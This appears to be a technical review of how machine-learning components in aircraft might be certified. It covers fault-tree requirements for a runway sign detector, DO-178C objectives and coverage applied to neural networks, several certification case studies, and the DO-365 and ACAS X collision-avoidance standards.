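In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) includes the network's wrong answers as basic events in the fault tree and calculates how well the network must perform. Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, acknowledges that this departs from the normal practice of reserving basic events for hardware.

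The example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. A network reports whether each camera image contains a sign, and ordinary software confirms the sign if the network finds it in enough of a run of 12 images. Pai takes the system and many of its numbers from an earlier study by Dmitriev and colleagues. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and the system must detect the sign within 85 metres. At that speed, the aircraft travels about 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 while braking. It covers the remaining 19 metres in about 1.2 seconds, so the system needs roughly ten images a second to get 12 in that time.

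The method has five steps:

1. **Set the target.** The pilots are also looking for signs, so a faulty alert is minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The fault tree allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the system fails to confirm. Pai halves this because an average flight passes two signs, which leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 5,000.

2. **Choose the voting rule.** The software confirms a sign if at least 6 of the 12 images show one. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more.

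3. **Find the permitted miss rate.** If each image has the same chance p of a miss, independently of the others, the chance of at least 7 misses is Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12. C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. The sum reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the limit at 0.1 to leave a margin, and the chance of failure then falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

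4. **Write requirements for the network.** It must miss no more than 10% of signs in the test images, and its true miss rate on unseen images must not exceed 12.4%. Pai also limits the share of misses in a run to 18.7%, which is the expected share plus one standard deviation.

5. **Calculate the amount of data.** The measured miss rate should be close to the true one. Pai sets the tolerance ε at 0.012, half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1, and allows a probability δ of 0.001 that the difference is larger. A general statistical bound, Hoeffding's inequality, gives n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), or 26,393 independent images from a representative set.

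A network that misses one image in ten can thus serve a function that may fail only once in 5,000. The result also gives a developer something to test, whereas a development assurance level alone would not specify how many signs the network may miss. However, if the limit on misses in a run applied to every run separately, three or more misses in 12 would exceed it, and a network with exactly the permitted 10% miss rate would exceed it in about 11% of runs even if its misses were independent.

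The larger difficulty is that the images are not independent, since they show the same sign in the same light over 1.2 seconds. Pai acknowledges this, but argues that developers can assume independence when setting requirements as long as they do not rely on it for verification. To verify the requirements, developers must test the finished system on realistic sequences against all of them, including the limit of one failure in 5,000.

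That last test is essential. If low sun makes the network miss the sign in all 12 images on 1% of approaches, and it misses 9% of images on the rest, its average miss rate is about 10%, as required. But the system fails on at least one approach in 100, which is 50 times the permitted rate. Showing directly, with 95% confidence, that the system meets the permitted rate would take about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure.

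The formula becomes even less believable with stricter targets. For a network that misses 2% of images, the same 12-image vote gives a failure probability of just under 10⁻⁹, the target for a catastrophic failure condition. That calculation doesn't justify putting such a network in charge of an uncrewed aircraft, because real misses come in clusters. Whatever hides an aircraft or a sign in one image usually hides it in the next.

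Pai lists other limits. The analysis assumes a working camera, uncorrupted data and no other objects that look like a No Entry sign. It leaves out false alarms and misclassifications, which makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be. The miss rate may also change if airports or weather come to differ from the conditions in the data. Pai gives reasons to think the method is valid but leaves full validation to later work. Parts of that work may come from the committees drafting ARP6983 / ED-324, since some of Pai's ideas have already informed their discussions.

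### How many tests it takes

The camera that warns of traffic had a target of one missed encounter in 100,000 if the manufacturer could not show that encounters were rare. The 3/n rule for error-free tests gives about 300,000 independent encounters without a miss. More exactly, the chance of no misses in n encounters, (1 − p)ⁿ, must be no more than 5% when p = 10⁻⁵:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 299,572.

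If the camera misses one, the developer needs about 474,000 encounters in all to support the same claim.

At ten images a second, a camera records the target of 300,000 images in 8 hours and 20 minutes, but if each encounter lasts 30 seconds, those images come from only 1,000 encounters. Successive images show the same aircraft against the same background, a little larger each time, so a network that misses the aircraft in the first will probably miss it in the second. If the network either detects the aircraft in every image of an encounter or misses it in every one, the developer has 1,000 trials instead of 300,000. From 1,000 trials with no misses, the developer can conclude only that the miss rate is below about 0.3%, which is 300 times weaker than the claim.

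In practice the images are neither identical nor independent. Statisticians often estimate the effective number of trials as n / (1 + (m − 1)r), where n is the total number of images, m is the number of images per encounter and r is the correlation between them. With 300 images per encounter and a correlation of only 0.1, the 300,000 images are equivalent to about 9,700 independent ones. Separate encounters may also be too alike if a test team uses the same two aircraft on the same sunny afternoon.

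A team that staged 20 real encounters a day would need 41 years to reach 300,000. The developer would have to run most of the trials in simulation, and would then need evidence that the simulated skies, aircraft and cameras resemble real ones.

### The documents of 2026

In March 2026, SAE International published *AIR6276 Use of Models and Tools for Aircraft Systems Development*, which uses "model" in the older sense of an abstract representation of a system, such as a simulation, and is not a guide to machine learning. It recommends that engineers identify which decisions depend on a model or tool, work out what an error in it could do, and then find ways to reduce that risk or gain confidence in the tool. Its two worked examples are a model for tuning a roll controller and a program that checks the connections in an avionics network.

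AIR6276 would cover a simulator that helps engineers decide how early the camera must give its warning. It would not cover the trained network on the aircraft, because SAE leaves the development and direct verification of software to DO-178C and similar documents.

In June, SAE International followed with the *AIR4757 ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), which gives more information on parts of ARP4754B that companies may find hard to put into practice. SAE may revise it as companies gain experience.

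Smaller aircraft have a different problem, because EASA does not always expect system-level development assurance for them. For the two lowest certification levels of small aeroplane, it expects none if a system's failure cannot directly cause a hazardous or catastrophic condition. The traffic camera, whose failure is classified as major, could therefore be exempt on a light aeroplane but need level C on an airliner. The software guidance is separate, but developers would not have to apply ARP4754B to the software's requirements. The standard for EASA's intermediate category, which includes some medium-risk drones, was still in preparation in December 2024.

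ASTM opened work item WK98413 on 13 March 2026 to deal with this kind of gap (ASTM, 2026). Regulators had noticed "advanced" and "complex" technologies appearing in lower-level aircraft that are exempt from development assurance. The item went to a ballot of ASTM's general aviation committee, F44.

EUROCAE has examined whether the whole approach suits new kinds of aircraft. The subgroup responsible set out to study drones and vertical take-off aircraft and had planned a draft for September 2024. *New Publication* (Taylor, 2026) announced the report on 8 December 2026 as ED-038, but the link to the document gives ER-038, which is the usual form for a report and also appears on the subgroup's page, *WG-63 SG-1*.

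According to Taylor, the report assesses where companies may need to tailor ARP4754B and ARP4761A to new designs and uses, and proposes further work to supplement them while keeping their principles. A report of this kind cannot supply a missing requirement for a trained model. Engineers who want to include the camera's missed detections in a fault tree still have to agree with the regulator on the method and the probability to use.

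## Software assurance: DO-178C

ARP4754B assigns the traffic camera's software to level C. DO-178C then sets out what a developer must show at each level. The evidence consists of requirements, designs, code and test results, with records of who checked them.

Much of DO-178C predates its 2011 publication. RTCA and EUROCAE set up a committee in December 2004 to update DO-178B, the previous edition, from 1992. According to *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012), the committee meant to improve the text "without raising the bar". The standard's basic method therefore comes from a time when people wrote airborne programs line by line.

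### Objectives and levels

The objectives include accurate requirements and tests that cover the code. Some objectives require independence, which means that someone other than the author must do the checking.

| Level | Objectives | Of which with independence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 71 | 30 |
| B | 69 | 18 |
| C | 62 | 5 |
| D | 26 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 0 |

The largest increase in objectives is from level D to level C. A level D developer mostly has to specify what the software as a whole should do and show that it does it. A level C developer must also document and check the detailed design and the source code. Moving from level C to level A adds only nine objectives, but the number that must be checked independently rises from 5 to 30.

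### From requirement to test

The camera system includes ordinary software that checks whether a detection persists. Its high-level requirement might be to confirm an aircraft when at least three of the last five images contain one. The low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write the code without making further design decisions: store the last five results, discard the oldest when a new one arrives, count the detections, and set a "confirmed" flag when the count reaches three. A tester then works from the requirements, feeding in two detections out of five and then three.

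Each requirement must be linked to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, as *Formal and Practical Elements* explains. The code is also linked back to the requirements, so a reviewer who finds a line that confirms an aircraft after only two images at night can ask which requirement it serves. If there is none, the team removes the line or records a derived requirement, one that does not trace to a requirement at the level above. Safety engineers must see derived requirements because nobody considered them in the hazard assessment.

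### Structural coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the requirements-based tests exercise. Any code they miss may indicate a missing test, a missing requirement or an unintended function.

DO-178C uses three measures. The last column of this table applies them to a line of code that sounds a warning if traffic is closing and within two miles.

| Measure | Applies from | What the tests must do | Tests for the warning |
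| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement coverage | Level C | Run every statement at least once | Closing, 1 mile |
| Decision coverage | Level B | Make every decision come out both true and false | Closing, 1 mile; receding, 5 miles |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Level A | Also show that each condition can change the decision by itself | Closing, 1 mile; receding, 1 mile; closing, 5 miles |

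If the programmer typed "or" instead of "and", both tests in the decision coverage row would still pass, because the two conditions are both true in one test and both false in the other. The MC/DC tests expose the mistake because the warning sounds when it should not, with traffic receding at one mile. For a decision with ten independent conditions, MC/DC typically needs about 11 tests, whereas trying every combination would take 1,024.

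### One program, two sets of weights

These measures work well when a programmer has written the behaviour as branches in the code. A very small neural network shows what happens when the behaviour is in the weights.

The network must warn a taxiing crew when the aircraft is more than 10 metres to either side of the centreline. Its input x is the distance from the centreline in metres, negative to the left. It has two neurons:

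h₁ = max(0, w₁x)

h₂ = max(0, w₂x)

The program adds h₁ and h₂ and sounds a warning if the total is above 10. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, the total equals the distance from the centreline on either side, so the network is correct. Suppose training produces w₂ = −0.5 instead, and a tester tries three positions.

| Position | Total, right weights | Total, wrong weights | Correct result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
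| 30 m left | 30, warning | 15, warning | Warning |
| Centreline | 0, silent | 0, silent | Silent |
| 30 m right | 30, warning | 30, warning | Warning |

Both versions pass every test. If the programmer wrote each "max" as an "if" statement, the code contains three decisions: whether w₁x is above 0, whether w₂x is above 0, and whether the total is above 10. The three tests make each decision come out both true and false. Each decision has only one condition, so this also achieves MC/DC, and both versions reach 100% of the coverage level A requires. But with the wrong weights, the warning fails everywhere between 10 and 20 metres to the left of the centreline. At 15 metres, for example, the total is 7.5 and the crew hears nothing.

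A careful tester would catch this error by trying 11 metres to the left, because the requirement states a boundary at 10. An engineer could also see by inspection that −0.5 is wrong. Neither method would work for the traffic camera, which has no written boundary to test at and far too many weights to inspect.

Coverage is even easier to achieve for larger networks. If the neurons use a built-in "max" function, their code has no branches, so any input runs all of it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give 100% coverage. Retraining doesn't affect coverage, because it changes the weights but not the code.

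### Which objectives a network can meet

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, of the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center, give the most detailed comparison of the objectives with machine learning in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022, first presented in 2021). They go through the objectives for a frozen network and treat the trained model as the low-level requirements, because it contains everything a programmer needs to write the code. The table uses their scheme, but its verdicts are somewhat blunter.

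| Objective | Applies from | Result for a trained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write, review and test high-level requirements | Level D | Meets it |
| Keep code, weights and data under version control | Level D | Meets it, though large data sets need extra care |
| Show that the code complies with the low-level requirements | Level C | Meets it emptily: the code reproduces the weights, right or wrong |
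| Achieve structural coverage | Level C | Meets it emptily |
| Trace low-level requirements to high-level ones | Level C | Cannot meet it |
| Identify derived low-level requirements | Level C | Cannot meet it |
| Cover the low-level requirements with tests | Level C | Cannot meet it |

When a network meets an objective only trivially, passing does not provide the usual confidence. The compliance check would detect a weight corrupted on the way to the aircraft, but it would also pass the network with w₂ = −0.5, as long as the program used exactly that value.

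The loss of derived requirements is arguably the most serious. The classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow had in effect acquired a requirement to treat snow as evidence of a wolf. In ordinary software, a reviewer could find the line of code responsible and send it to the safety engineers, but the classifier had no such line, so its developers could discover the rule only by studying its behaviour.

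Human review also fails, because reviewers normally check that low-level requirements are accurate and consistent by reading them, and reading a list of weights is pointless. Dmitriev and colleagues propose testing the model on data instead, and checking that the test data are correct and complete. This is a sensible substitute, but DO-178C has no objective for the number of images or for the miss rate on unseen ones, so a developer could cover a requirement to detect gliders with a handful of images.

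### The companion documents

Several other RTCA documents extend the method:

- DO-254 covers the design assurance of electronic hardware, including programmable chips.
- DO-330 explains how to qualify a software tool, which means showing that engineers can rely on its output without checking it by other means.
- DO-331 covers model-based development, in which engineers specify behaviour in an executable model, such as a control diagram.
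- DO-333 lets developers use mathematical proof in place of some reviews and tests.

Dmitriev and colleagues find that when a network is implemented in hardware, the difficulties with tracing and coverage reappear in the hardware description language that engineers use to design programmable chips. The European guidance they examined covered graphics processors only in cockpit displays, so running a network on one for any other purpose falls outside that guidance.

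DO-333 offers more help. For the two-neuron network, simple algebra shows that the warning on the left starts at 10/|w₂| metres, which is 10 metres for the right weights and 20 for the wrong ones. This result holds for every possible input, so it reveals the error that full coverage missed. Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues report in *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* that such proofs are possible when the network is not too complex, its inputs and outputs have limits, and engineers can express the required property mathematically. They can easily do this for "within 10 metres" but not for "contains a glider".

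Proof can still establish narrower facts about a larger network. Cofer (2023) presented a project that tested formal methods on stability, robustness and monotonicity. A robustness proof might show that no small change in brightness can make the network lose an aircraft it has detected in a given camera image. The proof would not cover an aircraft that the network missed in the original image.

None of the planned changes at RTCA would close the gap. In a June status report, the FAA (2026) lists DO-395, a supplement on off-the-shelf and open-source software, and DO-254A, a revision of the hardware document. The FAA plans a new advisory circular for each. The report lists no revision of DO-178C.

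### The case that level D needs no new standard

Every objective that a network cannot meet, or meets only trivially, applies only at level C or above. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a developer can satisfy all the objectives for a level D network with ordinary methods and no new standard.

The 2021 analysis is a theoretical argument, and nothing was built for it. It assumes a frozen network and does not cover ordinary software. In the process it describes, engineers write the high-level requirements in words and train the network as part of system development. The software team then turns the trained model into code. At level D, the team must test that code against the high-level requirements with normal and abnormal inputs, but does not have to trace or review the low-level requirements.

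The argument depends heavily on calling the weights low-level requirements. DO-178C has another category, the parameter data item, for files that change what software does without changing its executable code, such as configuration tables. A file of weights seems to fit that description well. Dmitriev and colleagues reject the category because the developer would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file, which they consider impossible for a large network. Even at level D, DO-178C has an objective that parameter files be correct and complete. The same weights therefore need an impossible check if the developer calls them parameter data, but no separate check if the developer calls them low-level requirements. A regulator who considered them parameter data could reject the whole argument.

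The FAA has accepted a level D neural network. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, developed a function that recommends a cruising altitude, using a compact network in place of a slower conventional algorithm. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, report that the company gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, its training data and process, and test results. Collins and the FAA then recorded an agreed method of compliance in an issue paper, the FAA's usual instrument for novel cases. A Collins representative told Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* that he doesn't think "we need to reinvent assurance" and that the work with the FAA, which was meant to test the path to certification, took more than a year.

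This is good evidence that level D is achievable, but it does not show that DO-178C was enough by itself, because Collins also needed an issue paper. The function was also easy to check. A conventional algorithm already did the job, so engineers could presumably calculate the right answer for as many inputs as they liked. Images from a traffic camera have no such reference, so people have to label them.

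AIA's *Policy Statement on AIML for Aviation* argues that machine learning should not face higher safety requirements than conventional systems with the same risk. That principle is fair, and regulators can follow it while asking for different evidence. If tracing and coverage give confidence in ordinary code but none in a neural network, a developer who offers only those two gives the regulator less reason to believe the network is safe than they would for ordinary code.

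### A runway sign reader at level C

Two years later, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) tried to extend the argument in *Runway Sign Classifier*, which describes a system that finds and reads airport signs in images from a forward-facing camera. An earlier version, which only informed the pilot, had met the level D objectives. The new one could trigger a cockpit warning or automatic braking if the aircraft was about to pass a holding sign without permission, and the team assigned it level C.

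They used two networks instead of one and made them as different as they could:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one pass | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them |
| Layers in its main image-processing part | 19 | 50 |
| Source of images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |

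Different people developed each network. An ordinary program, the safety monitor, compares the results and marks the output invalid if the networks identify different signs or if the positions they give are too far apart. The team argues that each network then needs only level D for the whole system to achieve level C.

They examined 23 objectives that go beyond level D, excluding those for source code and for planning and management. They report meeting 14 directly and covering another 4 by testing the model instead of the final executable code. They use the two-network architecture to justify the remaining 5. These include objectives that a network cannot meet, such as tracing low-level requirements and covering them with tests, and also statement coverage. The fifth concerns how parts of the code exchange data and control, and their table lists traditional methods for it as workable but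 not carried out.

The architecture therefore substitutes for missing evidence about each network, which works only if the two rarely make the same mistake. If each misses 2% of signs independently, both miss the same sign once in 2,500 times. If fog causes half of each network's misses and hides the same signs from both, they miss together at least once in 100 times. The monitor does not catch these shared misses, because neither network detects a sign and so their outputs agree. Dmitriev and colleagues took care to reduce common errors but do not report a measured rate of joint failure.

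The monitor divides the area where the two boxes overlap by the total area they cover, and accepts a result of 0.32 or more. The team chose that threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. Two boxes of equal size can be offset by half their width and still pass, since their overlap is then one third of the total area. Pai's method for the No Entry sign instead starts from a permitted failure rate and derives the network's requirements from it.

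Their treatment of data is the most reusable part of the work. Because the images serve as requirements, the team wrote requirements for the images themselves, covering three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. A tool then linked each image to the conditions it shows and counted the images for each condition. The published table covers 552 images, of which 48 show snow and 96 show fog.

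A reviewer can check this directly, but a count of conditions can be weak evidence. The listed conditions allow 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations, so at least 744 of them have no image in that set. Every requirement can have plenty of images even if a particular combination, such as a foggy dawn in Boston, has none.

The study stopped well short of an approved product. All the images came from simulators, and the team left out the camera and the checks on the source code. They also postponed a version for fully autonomous taxiing, which would need level A or B. Regulators may also reject the reduction to level D for each network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not grant such a reduction just because a network is part of a larger system, and Collins received none from the FAA for its altitude function. A developer would have to persuade regulators that using two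 different networks and a monitor justifies the reduction.

### A score for certification

The team in Munich left most of the checking to people. Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) propose automating part of it in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, arguing that manual review is impractical for large models and data sets. Their example is Air Sight, a level D system that uses a YOLOv8 network to identify military and civilian vehicles from a reconnaissance aircraft.

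The approach keeps DO-178C for the ordinary software and adds two layers, one for the data and the model and one for the people who use the system. Automated tests look for unbalanced data, unusual images, and poor performance with noise, blur or partly hidden vehicles. Human reviewers examine how the parts work together and whether operators can understand the results. Each activity gets a score, and weighted sums of these produce a score for each of four processes (development, verification, quality assurance and configuration management) and then a total out of 100. A total of 90 or more counts as "optimal assurance", 80 to 90 as "strong", and anything below 60 as "insufficient".

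The checks found that some image records lacked details of lighting or weather, and that noise made the network less accurate. They also found that operators struggled to interpret its output in complex, fast-changing scenes, and that the training data lacked some vehicles and conditions the system encountered in use.

Adding up the scores is harder to defend. With equal weights, a developer who scored 95 on three processes and 40 on configuration management would get 81.25, or "strong assurance", without being able to reliably identify which version of the network was on the aircraft. Under DO-178C, good test results do not make up for a missing objective. Sridhar and colleagues found a weakness of this kind, as Air Sight had no structured procedure for updates after approval, but it only lowered the score. A minimum score for each process would be an easy improvement.

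Like the earlier studies, this one covers only frozen models. Repeated automatic checks, which DO-178C does not require, could alert an operator that the data no longer match the surroundings. But the team had implemented only part of the method, on an experimental system, and no regulator had accepted the score as evidence.

### FAA-sponsored research at higher levels

The FAA has also funded research on functions whose failure would be much more serious. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) reports on a project that ran from September 2021 to September 2024. The researchers evaluated current verification and validation methods, then looked at newer assurance techniques and ways to limit the harm when a model is wrong. These included run-time assurance and contingency management (planning the aircraft's response to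 a failure in advance). The intended applications included autonomous flight control and collision avoidance.

They conclude that developers need better ways to manage the uncertainty in trained models, and they recommend new standards and certification processes specific to AI. They also call for more research on how people work with AI and how to monitor it in real time. These conclusions are compatible with the Collins approval, because a pilot can ignore a poor altitude recommendation, while an error in autonomous flight control may leave nobody time to correct it.

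A second FAA-sponsored report, published in July, tries out an alternative to DO-178C's list of objectives. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, use the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as a basis for approving software that existing standards cannot handle. An applicant argues that the product has three properties:

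1. Intent: the stated behaviour is what the aircraft actually needs.
2. Correctness: the product does what the statement says, in all the conditions the developers can foresee.
3. Innocuity: anything in the product beyond the stated behaviour does no unacceptable harm.

The example is a hypothetical aircraft that steers itself to the middle of the runway after touchdown. Neural networks use images from cameras on the nose and both wings to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading, and the autopilot steers using these estimates. Paul and colleagues, who mostly work at GE Aerospace, had previously tried the method on a level D system. They assigned level A to this system so that the arguments would have to address severe failures.

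They start from the hazards to the aircraft and work down to requirements for the networks, then build an argument for each property from smaller claims that need evidence. This removes the obligation to trace each weight to a requirement, which no developer could meet. The reason for the obligation remains, because to show innocuity the applicant still needs evidence about what the network does beyond its stated behaviour, including rules as unexpected as the one about snow and wolves. Paul and colleagues consider the approach promising for networks trained by supervised learning, but say it needs more work before it is robust and practical across different levels of criticality and autonomy.

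## Collision avoidance: the RTCA standards for detect and avoid and ACAS X

DO-178C governs how developers build and check airborne software, but the system's requirements have to define what counts as a good decision. RTCA has written requirements for collision avoidance that are detailed enough to test. DO-365, RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (2022), covers the equipment that lets a drone spot other aircraft and stay away from them. DO-385 and DO-386 cover the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which picks an escape manoeuvre in the last minute or so before a possible collision. ACAS Xa is for airliners, and ACAS Xu is for drones.

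| Standard | Latest version | FAA action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DO-365 | DO-365C (September 2022), with Change 1 (March 2025) | Covered by TSO-C211a, February 2026 |
| DO-385 | DO-385A (June 2023) | Advisory circular expected April 2027 |
| DO-386 | First edition (December 2020) | Covered by TSO-C211a; advisory circular expected June 2028 |

The FAA's technical standard orders set minimum performance standards for types of equipment. One of them, TSO-C211a, adds a class of detect-and-avoid equipment for flight near airports, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA releases TSOs for detect and avoid and air-to-air radar systems*. RTCA is already working on DO-365D. In Europe, EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2023-04* (2023) proposed allowing ACAS Xa, and an EU regulation allowed it in February 2025.

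DO-386 has not been revised. RTCA (2024) planned to publish a revision, DO-386A, in June 2026, with added logic for flight near airports. RTCA's *Draft minutes for Joint SC147/WG75 108th Plenary meeting on 12 June 2025* (2025) record that the FAA's programme office lacked the resources to update the standard and would write up the necessary changes instead. The FAA status report of June 2026 lists no DO-386A.

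### Well clear in feet and seconds

US operating rules require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, and to stay "well clear" of those with the right of way. The rules give no distance because a pilot judges it by eye. A drone's computer needs numbers, so DO-365 defines a zone. En route, a drone has lost well clear of an aircraft with a working transponder when three conditions hold at once:

- The two aircraft are within 450 feet of each other vertically.
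- On their present courses, they will pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally.
- A quantity called modified tau, roughly the time left until they are closest, is 35 seconds or less.

If r is the horizontal distance between the aircraft, c is the speed at which it is shrinking, and D is 4,000 feet, then

modified tau = (r² − D²) / (r × c).

Modified tau counts as zero once the aircraft are within 4,000 feet of each other. For two aircraft closing head-on at 400 knots (675 feet per second), it reaches 35 seconds when they are about 24,300 feet (4 nautical miles) apart.

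The D in the formula matters when aircraft close slowly. If another aircraft overtakes the drone with a closing speed of 20 knots, distance divided by closing speed is 35 seconds when they are about 1,180 feet apart. Modified tau reaches 35 seconds at about 4,630 feet.

DO-365 uses a smaller zone for an aircraft without a transponder, which the drone must find with its own sensors. The limits are 2,200 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically, with no time condition. DO-365 also uses a smaller zone near airports, with limits of 1,500 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically.

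A tester can check all of these conditions from the recorded tracks of two aircraft, without knowing anything about the software. DO-365 sets performance requirements but prescribes no algorithm, according to text from a related standard reproduced on GlobalSpec, an engineering reference site. A developer could therefore propose a trained algorithm, although it would still have to pass software assurance.

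### How engineers make the ACAS X tables

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which the US mandated after mid-air collisions above San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986. TCAS projects both aircraft's paths forward in straight lines and applies a long list of if-then rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that changing one rule can have far-reaching effects on collision risk and the number of alerts. TCAS has also produced more nuisance alerts as traffic has grown.

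ACAS X replaces most of those rules with a table of numbers. To calculate it, engineers describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken. It has four parts:

- **States.** For climbs and descents, a state consists of the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.
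- **Actions.** These are the available advisories, such as climb, descend or level off, and the option of giving none.
- **Transition probabilities.** The other aircraft accelerates at random, and the pilot responds after a random delay.
- **Costs.** A collision has a very large cost. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a smaller one.

A computer then finds the cheapest action for every state by dynamic programming, which starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards. Suppose a collision costs 10,000 points and an instruction to climb costs 100. With invented probabilities, the last decision before the aircraft meet might look like this:

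| State | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of climbing | Best action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same altitude | 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000 | 100 + 0.02 × 10,000 = 300 | Climb |
| 500 feet apart | 0.005 × 10,000 = 50 | 100 + 0.001 × 10,000 = 110 | Wait |

In one state a step earlier, waiting leads to the same altitude 10% of the time and to a 500-foot gap 90% of the time. The expected penalty for waiting is 0.1 × 300 + 0.9 × 50 = 75 points. The penalty for climbing is at least 100, so the table recommends waiting. In a simplified example from Katz and colleagues, the logic likewise delays its alert when two level aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, until it is clearer which will pass above the other.

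In flight, sensors give only an estimate of the state, so ACAS X averages the costs over the likely states. If the aircraft have a 70% chance of being at the same altitude and a 30% chance of being 500 feet apart, the average cost is 1,415 points for waiting and 243 for climbing, so the system issues a climb advisory.

Reinforcement learning often starts from the same kind of model, but its agent learns by trial and error, whereas dynamic programming calculates the best action directly from probabilities and costs that engineers specify. That action is best only for those numbers, and Katz and colleagues stress that engineers must tune the costs carefully to balance safety against unnecessary alerts.

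RTCA (2020) published DO-386 in two volumes totalling 1,935 pages, and the second volume describes the algorithms. Manufacturers look up values in the supplied tables, and testers check that the equipment conforms to the specified logic. This fixed logic helps two aircraft from different makers coordinate when they meet. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends a message such as "do not climb", and the other aircraft must then choose a compatible manoeuvre. TCAS uses the same scheme, so old and new equipment can work together.

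### The risk ratio

Jet airliners now collide in mid-air about once in 650 million flight hours. At today's traffic levels, that is roughly once every nine years worldwide, far too seldom to compare two systems. Engineers use simulated encounters instead and count near mid-air collisions, in which aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The main measure is

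risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it).

Suppose engineers simulate the same million encounters with and without the system, and 4,000 end in a near mid-air collision without it but only 500 with it. The risk ratio is 500 / 4,000 = 0.125, so the system has removed seven-eighths of the risk. Katz and colleagues report about the same ratio for TCAS when one aircraft carries it. When both aircraft carry it and their pilots respond, the risk falls by a factor of about 62, to a ratio of about 0.016.

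Suppose 440 of the 500 cases would have happened even without the system. In the other 60, the aircraft would have passed safely if the system had not sent them towards each other. Engineers count these induced cases separately because the overall ratio can be low even when the logic has a fault.

The simulated encounters come from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave when close together. For ACAS X, researchers fitted models to nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. The models preserve relationships in the data, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2022) also used simulation to support the FAA's safety case and equipment order for detect and avoid.

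A risk ratio can change considerably when the traffic changes. Suppose that, of the near collisions that would occur without the system, 90% involve an intruder flying straight and 10% involve one that turns or climbs unexpectedly. If the risk ratio is 0.05 for the first group and 0.8 for the second, the overall ratio is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.125. In airspace where the second group makes up 30%, the same tables give a ratio of 0.275.

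The result also depends on how the simulated pilots behave. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory. That encounter would count as a success in a simulation where every pilot obeys the system.

### Alerts close to the ground

A system could achieve an excellent risk ratio by ordering pilots to manoeuvre whenever another aircraft came near, so designers also limit nuisance alerts. One such limit is that ACAS Xa gives no instructions to manoeuvre below 900 feet on approach or 1,100 feet on departure. After the collision near Washington in January 2025, RTCA's committee agreed in June 2025 to study lowering these heights.

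In *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*, Rorie and Sadler (2026) took 12 pilots through scenarios with the current limits and with proposed limits of 500 feet on approach and 400 feet on departure. All 12 favoured lower limits as long as nuisance alerts did not rise drastically. The study could not test that condition because every scenario involved a real threat. Pilots also warned that the crew may think the danger has passed when an instruction disappears as the aircraft descends through the limit.

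The agenda for RTCA's *114th Meeting* (2026), on 30 July, included a motion to send the committee's report to the body that oversees its programme. Even with a fully optimised table, people still have to decide where the system should not issue an alert and judge how the crew will interpret the absence of one.

### Neural networks in place of the tables

The ACAS Xu tables take up more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for older avionics, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate an early version of the tables for horizontal turns. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory, of which there are five, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which is divided into nine ranges. It takes the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds as inputs, and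 outputs scores for five options: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

*Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes each network as having six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Each network has 13,305 weights and biases, for a total of 598,725. At four bytes each, they take up 2.4 megabytes, less than 1/800 of the space the tables need. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reported that the networks performed as well as the original table in simulation.

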